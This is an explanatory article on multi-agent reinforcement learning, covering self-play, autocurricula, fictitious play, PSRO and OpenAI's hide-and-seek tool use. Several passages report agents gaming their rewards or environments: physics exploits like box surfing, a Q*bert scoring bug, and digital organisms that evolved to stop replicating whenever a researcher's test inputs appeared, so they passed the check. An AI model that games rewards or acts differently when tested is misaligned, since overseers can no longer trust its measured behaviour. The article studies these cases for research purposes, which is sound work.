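# Unforeseen Strategies in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

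## Agents that learn from one another

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in the same environment. They may be opponents in a game, partners in a task or sellers in a market. As each agent learns, it changes the problem that the others have to solve, and the agents' resulting behaviour has often surprised the people who built them.

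*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI agents that played hide-and-seek and learned to build forts, climb into them with ramps and ride on top of boxes, although they received no reward for touching objects. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned the strategy game StarCraft II in a league where some agents were trained only to find weaknesses in the others. Two negotiation bots that Facebook researchers trained in 2017 drifted away from ordinary English as they bargained with each other. Pricing agents in simulated markets have learned to keep prices high without any agreement to do so. More recently, researchers have applied self-play, in which a system practises against itself, to language models.

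The evidence indicates that some of these behaviors would not have appeared in agents trained or tested against opponents that never change, but that others would have. Telling them apart requires a few definitions.

### Reward, policy and exploration

An agent in reinforcement learning observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well things went. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes, today usually a neural network. An episode is one complete run of the task, such as a single game of backgammon. The agent learns by trial and error, without being shown the right move. The training procedure adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely.

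*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard formulation, in which the goal of the procedure is to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Designers specify the reward but not the behaviour, so the behaviour can surprise them.

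This way of learning has two difficulties. The first is that reward often arrives late. In backgammon it comes only when the game is over, and the learner has to work out which of some fifty moves deserve the credit. The second is exploration. An agent that always repeats the best action it has found so far will never discover a better one, so most methods make it occasionally try something else. That works poorly when the better behaviour is a long chain of actions that is rewarded only at the end, because random tries almost never complete the chain.

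### When the other players learn too

With a single learner, the environment does not change, so the same action in the same situation has the same odds of success throughout training. Once a second agent is learning too, a move that used to win can start to lose because the opponent has learned to counter it. The first agent's experience then goes out of date while it is still learning from it. This problem is called non-stationarity, and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook by Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), lists it first among the field's challenges.

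How much trouble this causes depends on how closely the players' interests align. In a competitive, or zero-sum, game such as Go or backgammon, whatever one side gains the other loses. In a fully cooperative game, all players share one reward. In mixed games, such as bargaining and price-setting, the players' interests overlap only in part.

Two concepts from game theory help describe where learning might end up. Player 1 earns u₁(p, q) on average when it uses policy p and player 2 uses policy q. A best response to q is a policy p that maximizes u₁(p, q). A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing only its own policy.

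An equilibrium can leave every player worse off than another outcome would. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Zhang and colleagues use, two suspects each choose to confess or to lie. If both lie, each serves 2 years; if both confess, each serves 7; if only one confesses, the confessor serves 1 year and the other serves 8. Confessing is the best response to either choice, since it means serving 1 year instead of 2 if the other suspect lies, and 7 instead of 8 if the other confesses. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to confess and serve 7 years, although each would serve only 2 if both lied.

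Learners do not necessarily reach an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to rock is paper, to paper is scissors, and to scissors is rock. Two players who each keep switching to the best response will therefore cycle through the three moves forever. The equilibrium is to play all three at random with equal probability. Strategies that beat each other in a circle are called cyclic, or non-transitive, and large games contain them too. Computing an equilibrium is generally infeasible in complex games, so it serves more as a standard for comparison than as a point where training reliably stops.

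Researchers usually train agents for competitive games through self-play, in which an agent plays against current or past copies of itself. As Baker and colleagues point out, this is convenient because the opponent is always at about the right strength. It starts as a beginner and improves as fast as the learner does.

### Autocurricula

The term "autocurriculum", for the series of new challenges that learning agents create for one another, comes from a group at DeepMind. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) begins with a solitaire game on a 19-by-19 Go board. The player places black stones and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best strategy is to line the edge, and a player who discovers this has nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the game becomes Go,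 which has occupied people for millennia.

The example, however, both adds an opponent, White, and lets White learn. If White followed a script, the game would be harder than solitaire, but the other player would eventually have nothing left to learn from it. New challenges keep appearing only if White learns too. An autocurriculum is accordingly defined as "a self-generated sequence of challenges" that arises as several learners adapt to one another. The agents create tasks for each other by changing their behaviour, whereas in an ordinary curriculum a researcher chooses the sequence of tasks.

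Leibo and colleagues are motivated by what they call the "problem problem". An agent can become only as clever as its environments require, so cleverer agents need more and richer environments, and building those by hand is about as laborious as designing video games. They argue that social interaction could supply the problems without that work. Suppose player 2 changes strategy. Player 1's best response changes too, and player 1 has to learn both what it is and how to carry it out through elementary actions. Once player 1 has done so, player 2's strategy earns less reward than before, which gives player 2 a reason to change again. Each change can push a learner out of a mediocre solution it would otherwise have kept. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation", because the agent meets new situations while simply pursuing reward, as the other player's behaviour changes.

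Their account covers cooperation as well as competition. When a group shares a fishery, each member gains by taking more, but all of them lose if the fish run out. Punishing those who overfish can solve this problem, but it burdens whoever does the punishing, so everyone would rather leave it to someone else. Solving one social problem thus creates another. In the talk *Automatic Curricula in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Graepel (2020), one of the paper's co-authors, lists learning to cooperate in such dilemmas as an automatic curriculum, alongside board games and capture-the-flag.

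The 2019 paper, subtitled a manifesto, reports no new experiment and relies on evolutionary biology and other people's systems. It is also more cautious than its reputation as a charter for open-ended learning might suggest. Leibo and colleagues warn that in a game like rock-paper-scissors the same challenges keep recurring, so nothing accumulates. Forgetting has a similar effect, because if new agents lose the ability to beat old ones, long-abandoned strategies start to work again. Successful self-play systems therefore usually train against a large and varied set of past policies. When Leibo and colleagues ask whether autocurricula will generate enough variety, their answer is "Perhaps not." Researchers hope an autocurriculum will keep producing new tasks, but they have to check whether each system does.

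### Sorting networks, virtual creatures and backgammon

The idea is much older than its name, and an early example is Hillis (1990), *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*. In simulated evolution, a computer repeatedly keeps the better half of a population of candidate solutions, then recombines and mutates them. Hillis's candidates were sorting networks, fixed lists of compare-and-swap steps that put any sequence of numbers in order. Networks with fewer steps are better, and the best one known for 16 numbers had 60. Hillis first scored 65,536 networks at a time on random samples of test sequences, and the best network he got had 65 steps. He then evolved the tests too, as a second population of "parasites". Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 test sequences and scored a point for every sequence that the network it faced failed to sort. With parasites,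 the best network had 61 steps. Runs with a fixed criterion tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, but runs with parasites showed no such tendency after tens of thousands.

That is an early comparison of a fixed challenge with an adapting one, and the adapting one gave the better result. But Hillis also tried varying the tests over time and from place to place without evolving them, and he described only the evolved version in detail because it gave the most interesting results. His account therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from the tests adapting rather than merely varying. The improved network was also of a familiar kind and still one step longer than the best human design, so it was not an unforeseen strategy.

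In 1994, Karl Sims used simulated evolution to design virtual creatures, including both their bodies, made of jointed blocks, and the circuits that drove their muscles. In one set of runs, two creatures started on opposite sides of a cube and had eight seconds of simulated time to gain control of it. A creature scored by being near the cube and by keeping its rival away, which rewarded blocking as well as grabbing, and a variety of strategies and counter-strategies appeared. The video *Evolved Virtual Creatures* includes outtakes in which creatures found unexpected ways to cheat, but it mixes creatures from these contests with others that Sims selected for swimming, walking, jumping or following, which had no rival to beat. Surprising behavior alone is weak evidence of an adapting opponent, because evolution and reinforcement learning both exploit gaps in the scoring rule with or without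 an opponent.

TD-Gammon brought self-play to reinforcement learning proper. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that played both sides of a backgammon game, estimating the likely outcome of each position and picking the move with the best estimate. It learned by adjusting each estimate towards the next one, and the last estimate towards the actual result. Its weights were random at the start, so it played randomly, and games that take people 50 or 60 moves could last several thousand. It still learned elementary tactics within a few thousand games. A version given only the position of the checkers reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games. Tesauro added hand-designed features to later versions, which played far better, and version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point.

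Human players then learned from the program. For about thirty years, experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", which means moving a checker from their 6 point to their 5 point. The checker risks being hit there but may quickly become part of a strong block. TD-Gammon compared slotting with "splitting" the two checkers at the far end of the board by playing each option to the end thousands of times, and splitting did better. Robertie published the analysis in 1992, a few top players tried splitting and won with it, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from tournaments.

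Tesauro compared his program with an earlier one that had learned from expert games, so his result is good evidence that a program learning without human examples can depart from human habits. He did not train a second copy against a fixed opponent, so it is unclear whether learning to split required an opponent that also learned. He also acknowledged that backgammon suits the method because the dice keep producing different positions. Without dice, two copies of one program can settle into a narrow range of positions where a very bad strategy looks sound because neither copy exploits it. Researchers had already seen such failures in checkers and Go.

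### What counts as a fixed opponent

A fixed opponent is a player whose policy does not change while the agent trains or is tested. The term can refer to a script, which is a program whose rules a person wrote. Tesauro, for example, mentions a chess learner that trained by playing the public program Gnuchess, with encouraging early results. It can also refer to a frozen learned agent, which is a neural network that has stopped learning, or to a fixed panel, which is a set of opponents that researchers keep the same across tests so that scores remain comparable. In cooperative tasks, the corresponding term is "fixed partner".

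A scripted opponent contains only what its author thought of, but a frozen agent may contain tricks it learned earlier by competing with other learners. An agent that trains against it can learn to counter those tricks even though the frozen agent no longer learns. Self-play further blurs the line between fixed and learning opponents, because the learner keeps adding frozen copies of itself to the pool it trains against. Training against this growing pool does not count as training against a fixed opponent, but training against a single copy from it does.

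Training against a fixed opponent also differs from being tested against one. TD-Gammon trained against itself and then played human masters, who could adapt to it. Another agent might train in self-play but be tested only against a benchmark program, which makes it practical to run thousands of games. The objection to a fixed training opponent is that the behaviour would never have arisen, whereas with a fixed test opponent the policy may already include the behaviour but never meet a situation that brings it out. An experiment that settles one of these questions can leave the other unanswered. For example, a seeker that has learned to climb ramps will have no use for them against a scripted hider that never builds a fort.

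## What a learning opponent adds to training

### A fixed opponent becomes part of the environment

An agent that trains against a fixed opponent faces the same kind of problem as an agent that trains alone. To see why, start with the full game, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a Markov game: the next state depends on what every player does. With two players, P(s′ | s, a, b) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ when the agent takes action a and the opponent takes action b. Suppose the opponent's policy q never changes, so that in state s it always picks b with probability q(b | s). The agent can then average over everything the opponent might do:

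P_q(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b q(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

The same averaging gives the expected reward for each of the agent's actions. Because the opponent's action b no longer appears on the left-hand side, the agent faces a Markov decision process, the standard single-agent problem, in which the odds of each next state depend only on the current state and the agent's own action. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) relies on this step to let any reinforcement-learning algorithm look for a best response once the other players are fixed. If the opponent holds hidden cards or remembers earlier moves, the problem is harder because the agent has to infer what it can't see, but the agent is still the only learner.

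A decision process like this has a best achievable value. Once the agent reaches it, no change of policy can increase its expected reward, so training has no further improvements to reinforce.

Rock-paper-scissors shows what that can cost. Say a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and the fixed opponent plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. Then:

- paper earns 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 a game on average
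- rock earns 0.25 − 0.25 = 0
- scissors earns 0.25 − 0.50 = −0.25

Any mixture of moves earns less than 0.25, so the agent learns to play paper every time. This policy correctly solves the problem the agent was given, but it loses every game to a player who always picks scissors. Game theorists measure this weakness as exploitability, the amount a policy loses to the opponent best suited to beat it. Always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible. Playing all three moves equally often, which is the equilibrium, has an exploitability of 0, but it also earns 0 against this opponent, so an agent that started there would learn to leave it.

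### Cycles and fictitious play

When the agent trains against its own latest policy instead of a fixed opponent, it switches from paper to scissors, then to rock and back to paper, in the endless cycle described earlier. It always has something to learn, but it only relearns the same three strategies. *Meta-Learning in Self-Play Regret Minimization* (2025) uses this three-round loop as its example of how self-play can fail.

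Taking smaller steps doesn't solve this, because an agent that gradually shifts its probabilities towards whatever currently earns more still tends to circle the equilibrium without settling on it. According to *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025), such methods generally cycle, diverge or become chaotic.

In fictitious play, which dates from 1951, the agent plays a best response to the average of all past policies, whereas in naive self-play it responds only to the latest. Suppose the record in rock-paper-scissors begins with one rock. The best response is paper, and it is still paper after one rock and one paper. After one rock and two papers, scissors and paper are tied. If the agent switches whenever two moves are tied, it plays scissors three times, then rock three times, then paper three times, and repeats the cycle. After 15 games the record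 shows 4 rocks, 5 papers and 6 scissors. After 294 games it shows 97, 98 and 99. The average approaches the equilibrium even though the agent plays a single predictable move each time.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) analyzes a similar case, the coin game matching pennies, and finds that the latest policy is maximally exploitable at every step, while the average policy's exploitability goes to zero. In such a case, a team that saves only the final version of its agent keeps an exploitable policy. To play the average, it has to store the old policies and pick one at random at the start of each game. The convergence guarantee holds for two-player zero-sum games, but in general games, which include bargaining and price-setting, even the average may never settle.

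### Policy-Space Response Oracles

In a game like StarCraft nobody can list the possible policies, let alone compute an exact best response to a mixture of them. Lanctot and colleagues' answer was Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), which keeps the logic of fictitious play but uses reinforcement learning to find each response approximately. The loop runs as follows:

1. Give each player a set containing one policy, which acts at random.
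2. Play the policies against one another and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. From that table, compute a "meta-strategy" for each player, meaning a probability for each policy in its set.
4. For each player in turn, train a new policy over many episodes. In each episode the other players use frozen policies drawn from their meta-strategies.
5. Add the new policies to the sets, fill in the missing entries of the table, and return to step 3.

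Several older methods turn out to be the same loop with a different rule in step 3.

| Whom the new policy trains against | Method |
|---|---|
| The other player's policy as it is currently learning | Independent reinforcement learning |
| The most recent finished policy only | Iterated best response |
| All finished policies, with equal probability | Fictitious play |
| An equilibrium mixture of the finished policies | Double oracle |

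Fictitious play ignores how good the old policies are, so it can keep generating the same responses. Double oracle prepares an agent only for situations that some equilibrium policy would reach. Lanctot and colleagues compromised by giving every stored policy at least a small chance of being the opponent, partly because policies otherwise overfit to the partners they train with. The loop also takes a lot of computation, since the payoff table has Kⁿ entries for n players with K policies each.

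In step 4 the opponents are frozen, so the agent is solving exactly the single-agent problem described above, with a mixture of policies as its fixed opponent. The new challenges come from the outer loop, which changes the mixture after each round. An opponent therefore doesn't have to learn at the same time as the agent, as long as it is replaced once the agent has found an answer and the replacement depends on what the agent learned.

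### Skill and cycles in real games

How much a learning opponent helps depends on the game. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) proves that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. The paper writes φ(v, w) for how well agent v does against agent w, with φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v). In a purely transitive game, each agent has a rating f, and the result is the difference in ratings, φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w). In a purely cyclic game, each agent's results average to zero over all possible opponents, so every win comes with a loss elsewhere. The split can be found by setting each agent's rating to its average result against everyone. Subtracting the rating differences from φ leaves a remainder that averages to zero for every agent, so it is cyclic.

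In transitive games, where φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w), agents don't need opponents that learn. The v that does best against one opponent does best against all, so, as Balduzzi and colleagues point out, the choice of opponent doesn't affect the solution. Training against a fixed opponent is then the simplest method that works.

Training against a fixed opponent can be slow. In the Elo model, which chess uses for its ratings, the probability of winning, p, is an S-shaped function of the rating difference, and the slope of that curve is proportional to p(1 − p). This product is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so an agent that already wins 99% of its games gets roughly one twenty-fifth as much signal from the same improvement as an agent that wins half. Self-play avoids this by keeping p near one half. In this model, it only speeds up learning, because the best policy is the same with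 either kind of opponent.

In cyclic games, the choice of opponent changes what the agent learns. Balduzzi and colleagues compared methods on Colonel Blotto, where two players secretly divide 10 coins among 3 areas and whoever wins more areas wins the game. Self-play did worst when they judged it by its final agent. When they kept every agent it had produced, self-play slightly beat both fictitious play and training against the equilibrium mixture. Much of its apparent weakness therefore came from discarding the old agents. The strongest method was a new one that trained each useful agent against the opponents it already beat or tied, so that it became more specialised.

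Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the games people enjoy have the shape of a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents the number of strategies at that skill level that beat each other in cycles. The shape is very wide in the middle. It narrows at the top because the strongest players differ little in whom they can beat, and at the bottom because there are few ways to lose to everyone.

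"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go has very long cycles among strategies of middling skill, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. In the proof, each player begins by spelling out an identification number through the placement of its stones. Both players then look up in a shared table which of them is supposed to win, and play or resign accordingly. The table can contain any pattern of wins, including a single cycle through all the players. Go leaves room for at least 1,000 bits of such signalling before the result is decided, so it contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Nobody would play like this, and the proof doesn't show that a learning agent would run into these cycles.

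The evidence for the shape is experimental. Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about 1,000 players for most of the games they studied, mainly search programs of different strengths, including some that tried to lose. They then simulated a learner that repeatedly replaced the oldest member of a population with the weakest strategy able to beat that population on average. Small populations kept cycling through strategies, but above a critical size, almost all runs reached the best one. No population was large enough in an artificial game that was purely cyclic, while a single agent was enough in a purely transitive one. The researchers acknowledge that their sampling may not cover the strategies evenly, so the spinning-top outline is less certain than the existence of the cycles.

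If the picture is right, the variety of opponents an agent needs depends on how skilled it is when training starts. An agent that begins by imitating skilled people starts at a high skill level, where there are fewer styles to cover. An agent that starts at a lower level has to keep training against many old opponents. AlphaStar's training also matched the learner more often with the opponents it still found difficult.

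### What a fixed opponent takes away

A fixed opponent, like the scripted White player in Leibo and colleagues' Go example, presents a limited set of problems, although a very strong one could present more than an agent can learn to solve in any practical amount of training.

A fixed opponent's difficulty also doesn't adjust to the agent's skill. An agent loses to a much stronger opponent and beats a much weaker one whatever it tries, so the reward provides little information about which actions were good.

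In cooperative tasks, two agents that learn together might settle on passing each other on the left or the right, which work equally well. An agent with a fixed partner can only learn which side the partner already uses.

Finally, a fixed opponent doesn't revise its policy when the agent changes. It may react within a game, as a scripted seller does when it matches every price cut. But it will react the same way in the millionth episode as in the first, even if the agent has long since learned to exploit this.

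Designers can supply new problems and suitable difficulty without a learning opponent, for example by using fixed opponents of increasing strength or tasks that get harder. But jointly formed conventions and opponents that adapt to the agent require, by definition, another learner. The claim that fixed opponents would not have produced a behaviour is therefore strongest when the behaviour is such a convention or adaptation, and much weaker when it is only a clever trick.

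### Surprises and curricula without an opponent

Clever tricks are common even in systems with no learning opponent. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who work with simulated evolution. When Karl Sims rewarded his virtual creatures for speed over land, they evolved tall bodies and fell over. In water, some twitched small body parts so fast that accumulated errors in the simulator's step-by-step approximation of motion propelled them at impossible speeds. Another team evolved ways of walking for a simulated six-legged robot and asked for one in which no foot touched the ground, which they assumed was impossible. The robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

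An agent trained on the Atari game Q*bert found a sequence of moves after which the game failed to advance to the next level and kept awarding points. This raised the best known score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. In a 1997 student tournament of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board, an evolved player won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. The rival programs tried to enlarge their boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed.

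These stories were hand-picked from 90 submissions, so they show that such surprises happen but not how often. Most also come from evolution rather than reinforcement learning. They are still enough to refute the general claim, because they show that an agent can find an unforeseen exploit in a fixed simulator, scoring rule or set of rivals.

A few of the stories are closer to an arms race, with the researcher as the opponent. Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving faster replication, so he tested every mutant separately and deleted the fast ones. The organisms then evolved to stop replicating whenever the test inputs appeared. When he made the inputs resemble the normal environment, the organisms evolved to use their speed-up only some of the time, so some of them passed the test. He finally stopped them by tracking replication rates along each line of descent.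 The second trick evolved in response to his change to the test, and would not have appeared if the test had stayed fixed.

A program can take over the researcher's role of designing training tasks. The Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET), which Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) built at Uber AI Labs, trains simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses that it invents as it goes. It starts with flat ground and one walker. When a walker scores at least 200 on its course, POET may create random variations of that course with wider gaps, higher stumps or rougher ground. It keeps a new course only if a current walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, which excludes courses that are too hard or too easy. POET also regularly tests each walker on the other courses and moves it to a course where it outperforms the current walker.

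The courses that POET invented became very hard. Wang and colleagues took three that POET had solved and trained new walkers directly on each, with five attempts per course. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, while solving a course required 230. Those walkers had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, because falling carried a 100-point penalty. In a more sensible comparison, the researchers trained walkers on a series of steadily harder courses leading up to the target, with the same amount of computation. This often worked for the easiest group of targets but failed for the harder ones.

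Swapping walkers between courses also helped. One walker had settled into a kneeling shuffle on flat ground. Its copy on a course with stumps had to learn to stand up, and when POET moved that copy back to the flat course, the score there eventually reached 349, compared with 309 for the shuffle. Without swapping, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest category.

The comparison favours POET somewhat, since it had already solved all the target courses. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a method without a preset goal is hard to test in any other way. POET still supplied new problems of suitable difficulty without an opponent. Because its courses responded to the walkers' progress, the result supports the need for problems that change as the agent learns, and counts only against the idea that those problems must come from a rival. Wang and colleagues also note that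 self-play is limited because the task usually stays fixed, so a program can't learn to write poetry by competing at Go.

### When self-play stalls

A learning opponent isn't sufficient for progress, and theoretical work from 2025 and 2026 has clarified several ways self-play can stall. The best understood is cycling. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) notes that classical convergence guarantees mostly apply to the average policy, and shows how to convert some methods with that guarantee into ones whose latest policy converges. *GARIP* (2026) reduces cycling by pulling the agent towards a running average of its past policies, and proves that the latest policy then converges if it starts close enough to the equilibrium. The benefit appeared only in games where ordinary self-play cycles. In other games, something else must limit the agent, and *DiffFP* (2025)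 identifies two possible causes, local optima and a neural network that can't represent the better policy.

A different problem arises when one learner sets tasks for another, as in much recent work on language models. Unlike Go, this is not a zero-sum game. The challenger usually gets the most reward when the solver succeeds at some intermediate rate s. A reward of s(1 − s), for instance, peaks when s is one half. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues that a sufficiently capable challenger can reach its target rate with tasks that teach the solver nothing. A question whose answer depended on a hidden coin flip would have this effect, since the solver would be right half the time however long it trained.

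Experiments suggest that stalls like this are common. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) finds that when the challenger's reward depends only on how often the solver succeeds, its problems get worse during training and learning levels off. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that the average mathematics score of one such system, R-Zero, fell from 49.1 after the third round to 42.9 after the fifth. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) attributes the outcome to two safeguards, a filter on which tasks enter the training set and a reward tied to answers checked by something outside the two models. If either fails, training normally collapses, according to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026). *SCOPE* (2026) adds that more tasks help only if they contain something the solver doesn't already know, so its challenger writes them from documents that the solver has to search for.

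## Tool use and physics exploits in hide-and-seek

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment is the best-known case of learning opponents that kept creating new problems for each other. Baker and colleagues put a team of hiders and a team of seekers in a simulated playground with movable boxes and ramps. They rewarded the seekers only for seeing the hiders, and the hiders only for staying out of sight. Over several hundred million games, the teams developed six strategies in turn, most of them to counter the previous one. The researchers had not expected the last two.

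In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2018), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues had already used self-play to train agents with simulated bodies in physical contests such as sumo wrestling. The agents learned to tackle, duck and fool their opponents, all by moving their own bodies. Hide-and-seek added objects that agents could carry and fix in place, so one team could change the other team's surroundings.

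### The rules of the game

Each game has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine boxes and up to two ramps, along with immovable walls and rooms. Some of the boxes are long enough to serve as walls. An agent can push itself in any horizontal direction, turn, grab the nearest object and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Agents cannot push themselves upwards, so a wall stops them unless they find something to climb.

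A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 40% of them, or 96 steps, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores, which gives the hiders time to prepare. In each of the remaining 144 steps, the hiders receive +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker sees even one. The seekers receive the opposite. An agent that strays too far from the play area receives −10. Agents receive no direct reward for using boxes, ramps or locks.

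The agents receive positions and velocities as input rather than images. Each agent sees only objects in its line of sight, within a 135-degree cone in front of it, and has a ring of distance sensors. The agents train by self-play, with both sides using the current policy in every game. Training uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that limits how far one update can change the policy. In the reported runs, all agents shared the same network weights, but each acted on its own observations. Runs with separate networks also went through all six stages but needed more games.

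### Six strategies

The stages came in this order:

1. The hiders run and the seekers chase. As the seekers get better at it, running away becomes unreliable, and the hiders need some other way to break the line of sight.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders use the preparation phase to build forts. They push boxes together or against walls and lock them. The seekers can neither see inside nor move the boxes, so good chasing no longer earns them anything.
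3. After another 75 million games, the seekers push a ramp against the fort, climb it and drop in. A fort is now safe only if no ramp is within reach.
4. Some 10 million games later, the hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before they build. The seekers have lost the only tool they knew how to use.
5. After 380 million games in total, the seekers bring a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp onto the box and ride the box to the fort. Locking the ramps had kept the seekers from moving them, but not from climbing them.
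6. The hiders respond by locking every box before they build, which leaves the seekers nothing to ride. Baker and colleagues give no game count for this stage.

Ramp use took 75 million games to appear, while the defence against it took only 10 million. A likely reason is that a seeker has to fetch a ramp, line it up and climb it before it gets any reward. The hiders had already learned to carry and lock objects by building forts, and only had to apply those skills to a ramp.

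Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence to end with ramp defence, and no one had thought of a box as a vehicle. The earlier stages surprised them less because they had put ramps in the environment and given agents the ability to lock objects, so someone had already thought of both as tools.

The rewards alone would not have revealed most of this. When one team improves, its reward rises until the other team catches up, then falls. A flat curve can therefore mean that both teams are improving or that both have stopped. OpenAI makes this point in its blog post about the experiment, and adds that ratings such as Elo show that newer policies beat older ones, but not whether they use a new skill or a better version of an old one. The researchers therefore also tracked how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and when they locked them.

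### Box surfing and other gaps in the physics

An agent standing on a box could grab the box and ride it towards the fort. This was possible because the movement action applied a force directly to the agent's body, with no matching push on anything else, and worked whether or not the agent was touching the ground. Grabbing the box bound the agent to it, so the box moved too. A person standing on a crate cannot slide it across the floor by pushing off from it, because their feet push the crate backwards as hard as they push the body forwards.

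Both rules are reasonable shortcuts for a simulator, and they cause no problems until an agent has a reason to stand on a box. The paper lists surfing as a case where agents exploited small inaccuracies in the environment's design.

OpenAI's blog post showed three more exploits, which the technology site Packt Hub summarised at the time:

- Some hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly, in rare cases, when nothing penalised them for leaving the play area.
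- Hiders also removed ramps from the game altogether by abusing the way the simulator handled contact between objects.
- Seekers found that if they ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, they could launch themselves upwards.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) give more detail on two of these exploits in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour. The hiders removed a ramp by pushing it into a corner of the play area at just the right angle, so that it passed through the wall. The endless running, they write, happened in early builds where the ground had no boundary. Hiders grabbed a movable wall, held it between themselves and the seekers and ran backwards forever, so they always won. The researchers then added walls around the play area and a penalty for leaving it.

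"Always" is hard to reconcile with the "rare cases" in OpenAI's caption, unless the two accounts describe different builds. Either way, the exploit required very little from the opponent. A scripted seeker that only ran towards the hiders would have given them the same reason to flee behind a shield. Pushing ramps through the wall, however, gains the hiders nothing until seekers have learned to climb.

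### What the sequence depended on

The default run used batches of 64,000 samples, where a batch is the experience used for one update of the network. It reached ramp defence after 132.3 million games, or 31.7 billion steps, and 34 hours of computing. The stage-by-stage account above gives 110 million games, so the counts are best treated as approximate.

Batches as small as 32,000 needed about as many games but took more wall-clock time. The paper reports that training never converged with batches of 16,000 or 8,000. OpenAI's post makes the narrower claim that these runs did not reach ramp defence in the allotted number of games, so they may have been stuck or only slow.

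When Baker and colleagues randomised the layout less from game to game, fewer stages appeared, and the hiders sometimes settled for a cruder strategy of running away with a box as a portable shield. A hider that always starts in the same room with the same boxes can memorise one good routine, so it is under less pressure to find a general one.

Seemingly minor changes, such as reducing the minimum number of long boxes or giving each agent its own lock in place of a team lock, could greatly increase the number of games needed. Tool use also appeared in the appendices' other games and added objectives, some involving food, so the result is not peculiar to one set of rules. Competition gave hiders a reason to build forts, but whether an untrained hider could build one depended on the designers providing boxes of the right shape, and the two teams' learning could not make up for their absence.

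### Rewarding novelty instead of competition

Researchers can encourage an agent to explore without an opponent by rewarding it for novelty. In count-based exploration, the agent counts its visits to each state and receives a larger reward for reaching rarely visited ones. Baker and colleagues tested this method in the same environment to see whether it would lead to similar tool use.

The main choice here is what counts as a state. In the first version, only the two-dimensional positions of the boxes counted. This was a strong hint, because the agent could earn a novelty reward only by moving boxes somewhere new. The agent moved them, but in no apparent direction. Later versions included more in the state, up to everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe, and the agents interacted less with the objects. The researchers also tried random network distillation, a method that rewards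 an agent for observations that a second network still predicts badly. None of these agents built anything a person would recognise as a shelter.

As the description of a state grows, almost every state counts as new, even if only the direction the agent faces has changed. A novelty-seeking agent can then earn its reward without touching a box. Dharna and colleagues report an extreme case from the video game Pokémon Red. Whidden rewarded an agent for unfamiliar screens, and it stayed in the starting town, near animated water and flowers. Raising the threshold for what counted as a new screen fixed the problem.

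The comparison favors competition over these particular novelty rewards, but it relies partly on judgement by eye. The novelty-seeking agents were not rewarded for hiding, so it is unsurprising that they built no hiding places. They also had no opponent, so their failure doesn't show what a hider would learn against a seeker with a fixed policy.

### Five transfer tests

If hide-and-seek had taught general skills, the trained networks should have had a head start on related tasks. Baker and colleagues tested this by continuing to train them on five:

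- watch objects go past and count how many went each way
- find a box, lock it and return to the starting point
- discover the order in which several boxes can be locked, using ramps to get from room to room
- put boxes on marked sites
- build a shelter around a cylinder

The researchers compared networks first trained on hide-and-seek with networks first trained on novelty rewards and networks that started from scratch. Hide-and-seek training helped on the second, third and fourth tasks, but not on counting or building a shelter.

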